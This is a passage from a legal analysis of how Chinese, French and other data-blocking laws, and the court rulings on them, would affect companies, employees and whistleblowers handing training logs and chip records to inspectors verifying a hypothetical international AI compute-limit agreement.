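China's Ministry of Justice had written to the court promising to review any treaty request promptly. But over ten years the United States had sent China 50 requests for bank records. It received no relevant records for 35 of them, and it considered most of the responses to the other 15 late or inadequate. The judges accepted that another request would be futile. China's ban might have carried more weight if the treaty process it approved had worked.

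The US government conceded that the banks would break Chinese law by complying. The district court nevertheless found no case in which a state-owned Chinese company had suffered severe consequences for obeying a foreign court. It also thought Beijing was unlikely to punish the banks harshly because the Chinese state owned so much of them. The same reasoning would apply to a data centre run by one of China's state-owned telecoms companies.

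The banks had a good precedent in an earlier case with very similar facts, where the same appeals court declined to enforce a contempt order against a bank that would have had to break a foreign country's law on that country's soil. The Chinese banks arguably had a stronger claim, since the law they would have to break was their own country's. Tatel distinguished the earlier case because it was an ordinary domestic criminal matter and because there had been another way to get at least some of the information. An American court asked to enforce a demand for training logs under an AI agreement would probably find the same two differences. The demand would concern security, and since no treaty route exists for AI verification, the government could say it had no other way to get the logs.

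The banks' good faith also did not protect them from contempt, because civil contempt exists to secure obedience, regardless of motive. Under a narrow exception in the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, an influential summary of American law, judges may excuse a violation or reduce the sanction if the person is likely to suffer severe penalties under foreign law and has tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

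At least one American court has also rejected an objection based on China's newer data laws. In *Cadence Design Systems v. Syntronic* (2022), an American software company accused a Swedish engineering group of using unlicensed copies of its programs and asked to inspect computers from the group's Beijing subsidiary. The subsidiary argued that the Personal Information Protection Law required its employees' consent before it could send the computers to California. The magistrate judge noted that Article 13 waives consent when a company must meet a legal obligation, and he saw nothing limiting this to obligations under Chinese law. He found no conflict with the Chinese law and ordered the subsidiary to send the computers.

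The Transnational Litigation Blog pointed out that this reading leaves out Article 41, which bans giving stored personal information to foreign courts and has no such exception. But the party relying on a foreign ban has to show the court what the ban forbids, and the judge decides whether the party has done so. A log could therefore leave China because a judge in California read the law differently, even though Chinese officials would certainly want to approve its release.

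### The split over the French statute

English courts require the company to prove a "real risk" of prosecution by the foreign state. Showing that disclosure would break the foreign law is not enough. If the company proves the risk, the judge weighs it against the need for the documents. Where a treaty route exists, the judge also considers the delay and expense of using it.

The High Court judge Cockerill (2024) applied this test in *Thomas John Joshua & Ors v Renault SA & Ors*, where more than 145,000 claimants sued Renault and Peugeot-Citroën for allegedly fitting diesel cars with devices to defeat emissions controls. The carmakers were willing to hand over technical documents, but asked to do so through a commissioner under the Hague Evidence Convention, who would collect them with the French justice ministry's permission. Both sides agreed that this would remove any risk of prosecution.

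The carmakers had stronger evidence that they risked prosecution than earlier French defendants had. SISSE, the French office that handles these requests, had told them that direct disclosure would be an offence and that the office would have to report any breach to prosecutors. In May 2024, days before the hearing, the Paris prosecutor's office summoned Renault's general counsel and a senior lawyer at Peugeot-Citroën for questioning.

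Cockerill still found no real risk of prosecution. The 2022 reform had changed neither the offence nor the penalties, and no prosecution had followed it. SISSE does not decide whom to prosecute. The summonses could not concern a past offence, because the companies had not yet disclosed anything, and the summonses came shortly after the companies' lawyers had asked to meet the prosecutors. She also thought the companies had invited SISSE to object by asking it "questions expecting the answer no".

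Her last reason was that comity applied to France as well as to England, so French prosecutors would respect an English court's order and leave alone a company that obeyed it. This is the weakest step in her reasoning, since the statute exists largely to stop people from obeying such orders. Rouhette and colleagues argue instead that comity should have led the English court to respect the French law. The lack of prosecutions is much better evidence that the risk was low. Even if the risk had been real, she would have ordered direct disclosure and limited who could see the documents.

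Nine months later a Scottish court reached a different result in a similar case about Peugeot and Citroën cars. In *Iain Urquhart against Stellantis Auto SAS and others* (Lord Sandison, 2025), the French companies said they would cooperate voluntarily with a commissioner and warned that an ordinary letter of request could take the French justice ministry two to six months. According to Rouhette and colleagues, Lord Sandison authorised disclosure through the convention. A Californian court had done the same in March 2024, in a lawsuit between Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, after the French authorities warned that any other route would break the statute. In *The Recent Application by U.S. Courts of the Hague Convention*, Attias and Mahieu (2024) think American courts are generally becoming more willing to consider the convention.

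The treaty route was a small burden in these cases, because the companies were ready to cooperate and only the method was in dispute. In the English case, a commissioner with long experience of the procedure estimated the usual fee at under £8,000 and the wait for French approval at 5 to 15 days. Cockerill accepted that using the convention for the first batch of documents would have done little harm, apart from a backlog in the High Court office that sends such requests abroad, but she expected delay and uncertainty to grow with later batches.

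In the Ontario case, Canadian police conducting a criminal investigation wanted subscriber information linked to four internet addresses on servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud, the French cloud company that held the data, was not a suspect. heise online's *Canadian Court* reports that on 25 September 2025 Judge Heather Perkins-McVey ordered the French parent to hand over the information, because the company offered services in Canada and so had a "virtual presence" there. She accepted that the French statute applied, but saw no real risk of prosecution and treated the treaty route as optional. France had offered to speed up a treaty request, which it could have handled within weeks, according to CyberInsider's *OVHcloud charged in Canada over customer data production order*.

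privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a post by a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands, objects that rare enforcement does not change what a law requires. The author knows dozens of Canadian laws that the authorities seldom enforce and that people still have to follow. If Canada orders French companies to break French law, the post adds, it will have no principled objection when a foreign court orders a Canadian company to break Canadian law. These are good points about fairness between states. They are weaker as an answer to the test itself, which asks how much harm the court's order would do to the company.

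OVHcloud (2026) confirmed on 31 July that the Canadian authorities had charged both the French parent and its Canadian subsidiary with failing to comply with the disclosure order and with obstruction of justice. The company intends to contest the charges. So far, France has not acted on its threat against companies that disclose.

### The liability of the party that asks

The French statute also forbids requesting evidence, and Rouhette and colleagues object that the English and Ontario courts considered only the risk to the French companies. The only known conviction under the statute supports their objection, because the person convicted, the lawyer Christopher X, was gathering evidence for the party seeking it.

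A claimant's own risk of prosecution in France for requesting documents should probably not change the result in most lawsuits. The real-risk test exists because judges are reluctant to force someone to commit a crime, and no court forces a claimant to request documents. A claimant who fears prosecution can use the Hague Evidence Convention without being ordered to. The risk matters more for a verification body, because its inspectors would have to request records as part of their job, possibly in France.

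### A reason to prosecute

Under these rulings, a state that wants foreign judges to respect its ban has a reason to punish somebody for breaking it. The U.S. Supreme Court tied a statute's weight to its enforcement, the judges in Washington looked for past Chinese penalties, and Cockerill wanted evidence that France had begun to enforce its law. Yvon, reporting to the French Senate in 1968, had assumed that writing a severe penalty into the law would be enough to protect shipowners.

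To convince a court in London that it enforces its ban, France would have to prosecute a French company for obeying an English order, harming one of the companies the law is supposed to protect. Only later companies could benefit by citing the prosecution as evidence. That may explain why France has relied on letters, summonses and proposals for higher fines.

Enforcing the ban would not guarantee that a foreign court excuses refusal either. Cockerill would have ordered disclosure despite a real risk of prosecution, and the court in Washington gave most weight to national security. A state could instead make its approved channel for foreign requests quick and reliable. That would have removed one of the American government's best arguments in the Chinese banks case, although a French offer to act quickly did not persuade the Ontario court.

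### The Chinese orders of 2026

China's orders against the EU investigations of Nuctech and JD.com give a company better evidence to justify refusal than a general ban on giving data to foreign authorities does. Under a general ban, a judge has to guess how much the Chinese government cares about a particular file. An official announcement naming the investigation leaves less doubt and comes closer to the evidence the U.S. Supreme Court asked for, which is evidence of a state's interest in specific material.

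Chinese courts have also begun to make foreign companies pay for obeying foreign law. Casares-Lauritsen, of the legal network First Law International, describes a Shanghai Maritime Court case, published in June 2026, in which a Singapore carrier returned a cargo because the Chinese manufacturer was on an American trade blacklist. The court held that complying with the blacklist was no defence and awarded about 4.99 million yuan plus interest. The Supreme People's Court published the case as a model for lower courts. In 2024 the Nanjing Maritime Court seized a ship belonging to a foreign customer that had withheld about $11.86 million from a sanctioned Chinese contractor, and the parties settled.

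A judge in Washington could no longer say that China does not enforce its laws against obeying foreign measures. But both cases were private claims over cancelled business, and neither company had handed over evidence. No one is known to have been penalized under the Nuctech and JD.com announcements. Nuctech is also state-owned, so a judge following the 2019 ruling might doubt that Beijing would punish it severely.

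If a judge learned that a data centre operator had itself asked the Ministry of Justice to forbid the disclosure, the judge would probably doubt the operator's good faith, just as Cockerill discounted the French summonses. An operator that had applied for an exemption and could show a written refusal would have a much better claim to leniency.

The orders probably make the penalty look more real to a foreign judge without changing many outcomes, because the other factors still apply. Companies cannot use this argument against American penalties for breaking sanctions and export controls. Casares-Lauritsen notes that the agencies' guidelines for setting those penalties do not recognise foreign compulsion as a defence. The carrier in Shanghai likewise failed when it relied on American law, so a company caught between the two countries cannot use either one's law as an excuse in the other.

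### A verifier has no power of contempt

Courts can give little weight to foreign bans because they can fine those who refuse. The fines against the Chinese banks grew daily, and the court could fine even the bank that had no American branch, because it held accounts at banks in the United States. A verification body would normally have no such power. If an operator in Guizhou replied that Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbade it to send a training log, the inspectors could not fine it, and no judge would weigh the importance of the log against the risk of a Chinese penalty. The operator could therefore withhold the log even if China had never enforced the ban.

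Member states could let the inspectorate use their courts to obtain evidence. An American judge could order a Chinese cloud company with a subsidiary in California to produce logs for the inspectorate, if Congress had passed a law allowing it. Such orders would work only against companies with something to lose in the United States, and they would put the inspectorate back into the kind of dispute that led China to issue its 2026 orders.

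Otherwise the agreement itself has to give refusal a consequence. It could treat refusal as evidence, as American courts sometimes do. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company suing to recover property that the US government had seized during the Second World War could not produce bank records without breaking Swiss law. The Supreme Court would not let the trial judge dismiss the suit, because the company had acted in good faith, but it said he could draw unfavourable conclusions from the missing records. Similarly, inspectors could count the chip-hours covered by a withheld log as unexplained, and the operator's state would have to account for them by other means.

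An operator's refusal to hand over logs is weak evidence of wrongdoing where many operators refuse simply to obey the law. If refusal counted as a breach by the state, inspectors would not need to know why the operator refused. This would also put the responsibility on the only party that can lift the ban. An operator in Guizhou, for example, needs the Chinese government's approval to disclose its logs.

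## Handing over training logs, chip records and documents: the laws applied to six cases

Suppose an agreement forbids any training run above 3 million chip-hours, and a verification body in Geneva checks compliance. A Chinese cloud company has its head office in Hangzhou, a data centre in Guizhou and a subsidiary in Paris. It has declared 3,000 chips in Guizhou and one 40-day training run there, which makes 2.88 million chip-hours. The verifier suspects that the site has 5,000 chips. If all of them were used, the run took 4.8 million chip-hours and broke the limit.

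The verifier wants the training log, an inventory of every chip on the site by serial number, and the internal emails in which managers discussed what to declare. The log and the inventory are probably general data, the lowest grade under China's export rules. The emails contain names and addresses, so they fall under the Personal Information Protection Law, which has much higher fines. They are also the most likely of the three to contain a state secret, because staff could have mentioned anything in them, including a military customer.

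### The company answers under an agreement China has ratified

The company's safest course is to give the records to a Chinese ministry, which can pass them to Geneva. Article 36 of the Data Security Law does not restrict giving data to Chinese authorities, so neither the company nor its staff would breach it by doing this. China already handles foreign requests for criminal evidence this way. According to CTILS's *Law and Practice of Outbound Transfer of Litigation Evidence* (2025), an article by lawyers at the Chinese firm Jingtian & Gongcheng, the Ministry of Justice or another contact office checks the request and forwards it to the police, prosecutors, courts or state security. If they agree to help, a local office collects the evidence, and the company has to cooperate.

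The agreement might instead expect the company to upload the records itself. Article 36 may not apply, because the verifier would not belong to any foreign country, but no official has confirmed that reading, so a cautious company would ask for approval. The closest model for that application is again the procedure for criminal evidence, for which the Ministry of Justice has set up a Review Office. The office has 60 days to decide after it accepts an application, and can take longer over complex ones.

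According to the lawyers, both authorities take the view that a company with the Review Office's approval does not also have to apply to the Cyberspace Administration, even if the evidence is sensitive or large enough to need a security assessment. Evidence that a Chinese court has collected for a foreign civil case can also leave China without a separate export procedure. If officials treated evidence for an AI agreement the same way, a single approval would cover the log, the inventory and the emails. They would not have to, since the existing practice concerns prosecutions and lawsuits.

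Without such an arrangement, the company would have to follow the export rules for any important data and, in some cases, for the emails. If it made a mistake, the company and the responsible staff could be fined, but the mistake would not be a crime unless the records contained something like a state secret.

### The same request from a body China has not joined

If China stays outside the agreement, the verifier might still write to the company directly, perhaps because developers in member states rent its chips. Pekingnology's *On cross-border data access* (2022) translates an article by Zhang Peng, a researcher in Beijing, who says companies should tell foreign authorities to use judicial assistance or diplomatic channels. The Jingtian lawyers offer a model letter for this. In a criminal matter, the company must also report the request to the Review Office in writing within 30 days. Chinese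 law imposes no such duty in civil cases.

A request from an AI verifier fits neither procedure. The lawyers acknowledge that some foreign requests come from administrative investigations, which are not always easy to distinguish from criminal or civil ones, but they describe no procedure for these requests. The company might therefore find no office obliged to consider its application.

Chinese practice on civil evidence has become looser than the text of Article 36 would lead you to expect. Before 2023, a company that wanted to give evidence to a foreign court or arbitration panel had to apply to a centre in the Ministry of Justice, which reviewed the documents together with the Supreme People's Court and the Cyberspace Administration. The centre stopped handling arbitration in 2024, and by July 2025 it had told lawyers that it no longer handled court cases either. Unless state secrets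 are involved, a company now follows the ordinary data-export rules. If the evidence falls below their thresholds, the company can send it to the foreign court without approval.

This practice is hard to reconcile with a law that forbids giving any stored data to a foreign court without approval. The lawyers learned of it from conversations with officials, not from a published rule, and they warn that it may change again. A company could cite it as a reason to send a log to Geneva without approval, since a log of dates and chip counts is probably below the thresholds. The company would be relying on officials treating AI verification like a commercial lawsuit, but they would probably consider it closer to a foreign prosecution, because the findings could lead other governments to stop selling chips to China.

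The Ministry of Justice could also remove the doubt by declaring the verifier's request improper under Decree 835, as it did with the EU's requests about Nuctech and JD.com. The company would then need an exemption before it could answer.

Decree 834, the regulation on supply chains, also lets the government take countermeasures if the verifier's members restrict trade with China. Article 16, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* (2026), requires organisations and individuals in China to comply with the countermeasures. The authorities can exclude those who don't from public contracts and restrict their trade, data transfers and freedom to leave the country.

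Asking the Paris subsidiary would help only with records it holds. Article 36 does not cover emails stored only in Paris, but the French blocking statute might. The statute's treaty exception would protect the subsidiary only if France had joined the agreement and the agreement provided for handing over emails.

### An engineer in China sends the chip inventory unasked

An engineer in Guizhou notices that the inventory lists 5,000 chips, not the declared 3,000, and emails the file to the verifier in Geneva. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law covers volunteered data too. If officials regarded the verifier as a foreign enforcement body, she could be fined up to 1 million yuan under the harsher reading of the law, or more if the consequences were serious.

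The criminal law is a greater risk to her. Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who unlawfully gives state secrets or intelligence to recipients abroad, and a 2001 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court defines intelligence as non-public matters that concern national security and interests. An inventory could therefore count as intelligence even if it isn't marked secret. The maximum sentence is five years in minor cases, and the ordinary sentence is five to ten years. Especially serious cases can bring life imprisonment, and Article 113 allows a death sentence if the harm to the state is particularly grave.

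A purely commercial data centre is a better fit for Article 219-1, which China added to the Criminal Law in 2021. It punishes people who unlawfully give trade secrets to anyone overseas, with up to five years in prison, or five years or more in serious cases. The recipient does not have to be a court or an enforcement body, so it would not matter whether China had joined the agreement. A chip inventory is a trade secret if the company keeps it confidential and it has commercial value, which it probably does because competitors would like to know how many chips the company has.

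Articles 32 and 51 of the Data Security Law also forbid getting data by theft or other illegal means, so logging in with a colleague's password to get the file would be a separate breach. Those articles are less likely to apply if she used the inventory every day at work.

She has no practical way to get approval. The Review Office considers requests to volunteer evidence in foreign criminal cases only from applicants protecting their own rights or interests. The application must include the opinion of any regulator that oversees the applicant and a statement that the disclosure respects contractual confidentiality duties. An engineer with an ordinary confidentiality clause in her employment contract could not truthfully make that statement. Applying would also reveal to the authorities who she was and what she had found.

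### An employee in France answers a foreign AI institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, emails an employee of the Paris subsidiary to ask how many chips the Guizhou run used. She replies that it used 5,000.

The institute is a foreign public authority, so Article 1 of the French blocking statute could apply. But disclosing the number of chips in a Chinese data centre is unlikely to affect the French interests that the article protects.

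Article 1 bis is more dangerous for her because it has no harm test. Her reply is probably lawful if the institute is doing research, but if it is helping another department build a case about smuggled chips, the same one-line reply could be an offence, because the chip count would be evidence for foreign proceedings. She may not be able to tell from the email which it is doing. To be safer, the subsidiary could first ask SISSE, the French economic-security service, for an opinion.

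Under Article 121-2 of the French Penal Code, her employer is criminally liable only for offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf. The company could therefore be fined too if the subsidiary's managing director approved the reply, but a technician who answered without telling anyone would probably face the charge alone.

Chinese law could affect her colleagues if she looked up the figure on a server in Guizhou, because remote access counts as a data export. A single chip count should not need a security assessment. If she forwarded the managers' emails, her colleagues could be asked why they had given her access, and the EU's privacy rules would also apply to the names in the emails.

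### Inspectors read the records on screen and copy nothing

In this case the Chinese government has admitted the inspectors to the data centre. A manager opens the log, the inventory and some emails on a screen, and the inspectors read them and leave without any files. Because the data stays in China, the manager does not need a data-export security assessment.

In the National People's Congress' Chinese text, Article 36 forbids providing stored data to the foreign bodies it names, whether or not the data leaves the country or the recipient keeps a copy. If the article applied to the inspectorate at all, showing the inspectors a screen would probably need approval, just as sending them a file would. A government that invites inspectors to read a log has presumably approved that, but it may not have approved access to the emails, so the manager would be wise to get the scope of the permission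 in writing.

Inspectors may find it difficult to avoid copying any data. The Jingtian lawyers count photographs, written descriptions of objects and records of what a witness said as data, so in their view an inspector who takes a notebook reading "5,000 chips" to Geneva is exporting data. The export rules should not prevent this, since one number about one site is almost certainly general data. In this case, that number is enough to show that the declaration was false.

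Technology is more sensitive, because showing a controlled chip design to a foreign inspector counts as an export even on site, and could need a licence from MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry. In a note on Mondaq (2026), the law firm Han Kun advises companies to consider whether remote access, cloud storage or even oral communication could count as transferring controlled technology.

The inspectors might want to question an engineer while they look at the screen. Chinese law bars foreign courts from examining witnesses in China, even by telephone or video, according to the Jingtian lawyers. The Securities Law also bars foreign securities regulators from investigating directly in China, according to Zhang Peng's article. These rules don't cover an AI inspectorate, but they suggest that Chinese officials would expect inspectors to get permission for interviews as well as for reading documents.

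### A foreign parent pulls the log from a server in China

In this case, the data centre in Guizhou belongs to the Chinese subsidiary of a French company. An administrator in Paris downloads the log and the emails from the Chinese server, and the French company sends them to Geneva.

Copying the log to Paris is probably allowed, since it is general data. The emails are riskier because they contain personal information. In September 2025, police penalised the fashion brand Dior's Shanghai company, rather than the French headquarters that received the data, for exporting customers' data without the required procedures. Geopolitechs' *China’s regulator issues first-ever penalty against a European company* notes that the announcement did not mention a fine and infers that the penalty was probably only a warning.

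A subsidiary can be punished even if nobody abroad has used the data. In the same month, regulators in Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou, gave a local company a warning because, among other failings, some of its devices were set to synchronise data to the cloud, although the incident had caused no serious harm. The operator of a data centre in Guizhou could face similar questions if it gave a foreign parent unrestricted access to its servers.

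Sending the log on to Geneva could make the subsidiary liable if it knowingly took part. The Jingtian lawyers say companies sometimes present the transfer of evidence to a foreign affiliate or law firm as ordinary business, and the recipient then passes it to the foreign authority. They regard this as evasion in criminal cases, because the law on criminal assistance applies if the real purpose is a foreign prosecution. In civil cases, though, they suggest a very similar arrangement, in which the company can name an overseas affiliate or law firm as the recipient if a foreign court refuses to sign the export paperwork.

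The reason for the transfer therefore matters, and the dates may show what it was. If Paris had downloaded the log every week for years to plan its use of the chips, the subsidiary could plausibly say that it was providing business data. That claim would be much harder to believe if the first download came the day after the verifier's letter.

The wording of Article 36 does not cover the French parent, which is outside China, but China could still pursue it under Article 2 of the Data Security Law or put it on the Malicious Entity List. Wang Xue (2025), a law lecturer at Inner Mongolia University, argues in *Global Law Review* that China needs more than defensive measures when foreign authorities demand data from whoever controls it. She wants China to enforce its blocking law more strongly, which would increase the risk for companies like this one.

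### The six cases compared

The table lists maximum penalties. In the last column, "settled" means a statute's wording or a decided case answers the question, and "inferred" means there is no ruling on it.

| Case | Main rules | Who is liable | Fine or crime, and the maximum | Who could approve | Settled or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company answers; China is a member | Data Security Law, Articles 36 and 46; personal information rules for the emails | Company and responsible staff | Fine: 5 million yuan, 10 million for important data, 50 million or 5% of turnover for personal information | A ministry named for the purpose; Cyberspace Administration for exports | Fines settled; one approval for everything inferred |
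| Company answers; China is not a member | The same, and possibly Decrees 834 and 835 | Company and responsible staff | The same fines; limits on trade, data and travel for breaching certain orders | Ministry of Justice after a declaration; otherwise unclear | Powers settled; use against a verifier inferred from the EU cases |
| Engineer in China sends the inventory | Data Security Law, Article 36; Criminal Law, Articles 111 and 219-1 | Engineer; employer if its controls were weak | Crime: life in prison or, in the gravest cases, death; a fine if no crime is involved | Nobody, in practice | Offences settled; whether an inventory qualifies inferred |
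| Employee in France answers an institute | French blocking statute, Articles 1 and 1 bis | Employee; company if its representative acted for it | Crime: 6 months and €18,000; €90,000 for the company | Nobody; SISSE gives an opinion | Offence settled; the purpose of the request must be proved |
| Inspectors read a screen in China | Data Security Law, Article 36; Export Control Law for technology | Company and the staff who open the files | Fine: 5 million yuan, or more for controlled technology | Government that admits the inspectors; MOFCOM for technology | Inferred |
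| Foreign parent submits the log | Data Security Law, Articles 2 and 36; export rules | Chinese subsidiary and its staff; possibly the parent | Fine: as for a Chinese company that answers directly | As for a Chinese company that answers directly | Subsidiary's liability settled for personal information, inferred for logs |

### Who pays, the employer or the employee

When a Chinese company decides to hand over records, the company bears most of the penalty. Under Article 48 of the Data Security Law, the maximum fine for responsible staff is a tenth of the company's. Fines in a January 2026 case in Hunan province were in the same proportion, although the case did not involve a foreign authority. The province's internet regulator fined a technology company 300,000 yuan and one of its executives 30,000 yuan after the company subcontracted data processing without its client's consent and gave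 personal information to another firm without authorisation (MLex, *Tech company, executive in China's Hunan fined over data security lapses*, 2026).

The regulator in Hunan fined an executive, but the law also covers other staff who are directly responsible, which could include the technician who uploaded the file. A technician who doubted whether the company had approval would do well to ask for the instruction in writing, though that might not prevent a fine.

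An employee who acts alone is in a much worse position than her employer. In the case of the chip inventory, the engineer could go to prison, while the company might escape penalty by proving it was not at fault. If its controls had been weak, it could be fined up to 500,000 yuan under Article 45 of the Data Security Law, or up to 2 million yuan after a large leak. The company could also sue her, and she might have to pay for contracts it lost, because Article 52 makes anyone who breaks the law liable for the harm they cause to others.

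French law also treats individuals more harshly than companies, because only individuals can go to prison. A manager's instruction would not excuse the employee in Paris, because the French defence of obeying orders covers only commands from a legitimate public authority.

The employer also has better ways to reduce its risk. It can hire lawyers, ask a ministry and delay its answer until the ministry replies. It can send the model letter of refusal without losing anything in China. An engineer who finds an undeclared training run can't openly ask the ministry without risking her job, and possibly an investigation, before the verifier has learned anything.

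### Reporting a breach inside China

Article 12 of the Data Security Law gives everyone the right to report violations. The department that receives the report must handle it promptly, keep the person's identity confidential and protect their lawful rights. An engineer might reasonably expect this to protect her if she reported the 5,000 chips.

Article 12 of the Data Security Law probably would not protect her, even if she reported the treaty violations to a Chinese ministry, because it covers only violations of that law, and a training run above a treaty limit is not one. She would need to find a data offence in the same facts, such as the company training the model on stolen personal records. A false declaration to a treaty inspectorate would be covered only if another Chinese law made it reportable.

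The article also protects only reports made to the responsible Chinese departments, not reports to an inspectorate, a foreign institute or a newspaper. The whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues propose would be narrow in scope and keep reports out of public view. That could make it harder for the employer to identify who reported, but it would not make the report lawful in China.

Officials would have their own reasons to act on the engineer's report if the company had deceived the ministry, but if the ministry already knew about the run, her report would only identify her.

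### Bans on leaving the country

Decree 841, a State Council regulation on entering and leaving China, took effect on 15 September 2026. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other departments may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has broken rules on export control or technology transfer in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The Chinese and English texts in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) limit exit bans on two other grounds to between six months and three years, but set no limit for this one.

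The ban requires both a violation and a risk to security. According to Han Kun's note, a person's job or employer is not enough to justify a ban, but the firm advises AI and chip researchers to take particular care. An engineer who gave inspectors controlled chip designs would easily meet the requirements, but one who sent a log of dates and chip counts probably would not, because the log is not controlled technology.

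The Chinese text could be read more widely, because it refers to export control, technology trade "and other" rules, which might include the rules on data exports. The summary in Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) mentions only export control and technology trade. That favours the narrower reading, but a ministry would not have to follow a summary.

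Officials must normally give the person written notice of the facts, reasons and legal basis for the decision, and of how to challenge it. They can omit the notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Since cases involving an AI verifier would almost always concern national security, an engineer might not learn of the ban until reaching the airport.

The authorities could stop people from travelling even without the decree. In March 2026, they reportedly barred the chief executive of Manus, a Chinese AI company, from leaving the country while they reviewed Meta's purchase of the company. CISTEC links that case to Article 4, which it says gives such bans a clear legal basis even without an export-control violation. This slightly overstates the technology ground, which requires a breach of some rule. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control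 regime* (2026) expects Chinese companies to become more cautious about technology exports as a result.

Article 4 also lets the departments concerned stop Chinese citizens from leaving China for up to three years after their return if they broke the law abroad and endangered national security or interests. If the employee who answered the British institute from Paris were Chinese, her reply could lead to such a ban when she next returned to China. It is unclear whether she must have broken French law or Chinese law, or whether breaking either would be enough.

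Article 4 does not cover foreign employees, but the Exit and Entry Administration Law bars foreigners from leaving China if they are suspects in a criminal case, or if a court forbids it because of an unfinished civil case. If a Canadian engineer's employer sued her over the inventory, a court could therefore stop her from leaving.

### Good motives and true reports

The Chinese bans have no exception for people who act in good faith. Article 36 applies regardless of why someone provided the data. Article 111 of the Criminal Law does not require a wish to harm China. Under the Supreme People's Court's interpretation, for unmarked material, it is enough that the person knew, or should have known, that it concerned national security.

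It does not help the engineer that the report is true. If she had invented the inventory, she would not have handed over data stored in China or revealed a secret. The law forbids her to give the verifier the genuine file, which is the evidence it needs. The Swiss courts likewise convicted the Zurich asset manager although the files he gave American prosecutors were genuine.

Motive could still affect the punishment. Chinese administrative law requires a fine to fit the seriousness of the act, and Latham & Watkins explains that regulators can reduce penalties for people who cooperate with investigators or limit the harm. They can waive the penalty for a first violation that caused minor harm and was promptly corrected. But a whistleblower can't easily correct a disclosure, because the inspectorate will already have read the file. If her report exposed a breach of the agreement, officials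 are also unlikely to consider the harm minor.

Article 21 of the Chinese Criminal Law and Article 122-7 of the French Penal Code excuse some acts that were necessary to avert a danger, so they could in principle protect someone who revealed a training run about to cause a disaster. The danger must already be present or, under the French article, imminent. Neither article would normally protect someone who handed over a chip count showing that a limit was broken last spring.

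France comes closest to giving whistleblowers a real defence. Article 122-9 of the Penal Code protects a whistleblower who reveals a legally protected secret, if the disclosure is necessary and proportionate and follows the procedure in a 2016 law known as Sapin II. Since 2022 that law has covered reports about breaches of an international commitment that France has ratified, so a report of an oversized training run would probably qualify if France had ratified the AI agreement.

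The employee in Paris faces two problems. The blocking statute forbids communicating certain information whether or not it is secret, so a defence for revealing secrets may not apply. Sapin II directs reports to the employer, the French authorities, the courts or EU bodies, but does not list a British institute or an inspectorate in Geneva.

She could report to a French authority first. If it did not act properly within the legal time limit, Sapin II would allow her to make the chip count public, and the inspectors in Geneva could then read it.

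## How treaties have lifted such bans, and what an AI agreement would need

Most of these bans no longer block a disclosure once the state that enacted them has agreed to it. In effect, they let a government veto disclosures by its own companies, and it can give up that veto by joining an agreement. The effect of joining alone varies from law to law.

| Effect of joining an AI agreement | Laws | What would still be missing |
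|---|---|---|
| An exception protects the disclosures the agreement provides for | French blocking statute; US bulk data rule | Wording that covers each kind of record and each person who supplies it |
| The ban no longer reaches the organisation | Russian Criminal Code, Articles 284.3 and 294.1 | Protection from Article 275.1, on confidential cooperation |
| Foreign demands can become enforceable | GDPR, Article 48; EU Data Act, Article 32 | Safeguards for personal data |
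| Officials gain a reason to approve | Data Security Law, Article 36; Swiss Criminal Code, Article 271 | The approval or permit itself |
| None by itself | Chinese Criminal Law, Articles 111 and 219-1; US export regulations | Official authorisation, or a new licence exception |

China's rule would need the most attention in an AI agreement. The agreement would guide the competent authority, but the company would still have to wait for that authority's approval. Article 31 of China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023 requires the state to carry out its treaties, but not in ways that harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests. A ministry that wanted to hold back a training log could cite that condition without China leaving the agreement.

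Chinese regulators have nevertheless opened stored records to a foreign inspector on a large scale, in a dispute over company audits.

### How American inspectors reached Chinese audit papers

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed in the United States. Inspectors read an auditor's working papers, which record what the auditor checked and how, and include bank confirmations and interview notes. An AI verifier would use a training log in much the same way, to check a declared result against the record behind it.

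The board inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but it first got full access in mainland China and Hong Kong in 2022. The Accountant attributes the earlier refusal of access to Chinese rules that keep business records in the country and to laws on state secrets. Article 177 of the Securities Law, in force in its present form since March 2020, bars foreign securities regulators from gathering evidence directly in China. It also forbids anyone to send documents about securities business out of China without consent from the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) and the other departments concerned. However, the same article lets the CSRC set up cooperation with foreign regulators.

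Audit firms were the first to be penalized over this conflict. In January 2014 an SEC administrative judge ordered a six-month suspension of the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks because they withheld working papers in fraud investigations. The firms had argued that Chinese law forbade them to comply. In February 2015 they settled for $500,000 each, and the suspension never took effect.

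The CSRC said it respected the PCAOB's mandate but thought international norms called for "a framework of international cooperative arrangement", and it had proposed joint inspections several times by December 2021, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. Under the confidentiality rules it then applied, Chinese authorities were to carry out most of any on-site inspection and foreign regulators were to rely on the results. The PCAOB would not rely on another regulator's inspections, and wanted to choose the firms and audits itself, see complete audit papers, keep what it needed, and question everyone involved.

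American pressure grew after April 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented about 2.2 billion yuan of sales. That August the Trump administration recommended removing Chinese companies from American exchanges by January 2022 if they failed to meet audit requirements. The CSRC responded by calling for frank dialogue, according to Caixin's *China Urges Frank Dialogue on Cross-Border Audit Reviews* (2020).

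In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban American trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB found for three years running that a foreign authority's position had blocked inspections of the company's audit firm. Congress later cut the period to two years. The PCAOB made its first such finding in December 2021, covering 15 audit firms that had signed reports for 191 public companies worth about $1.9 trillion.

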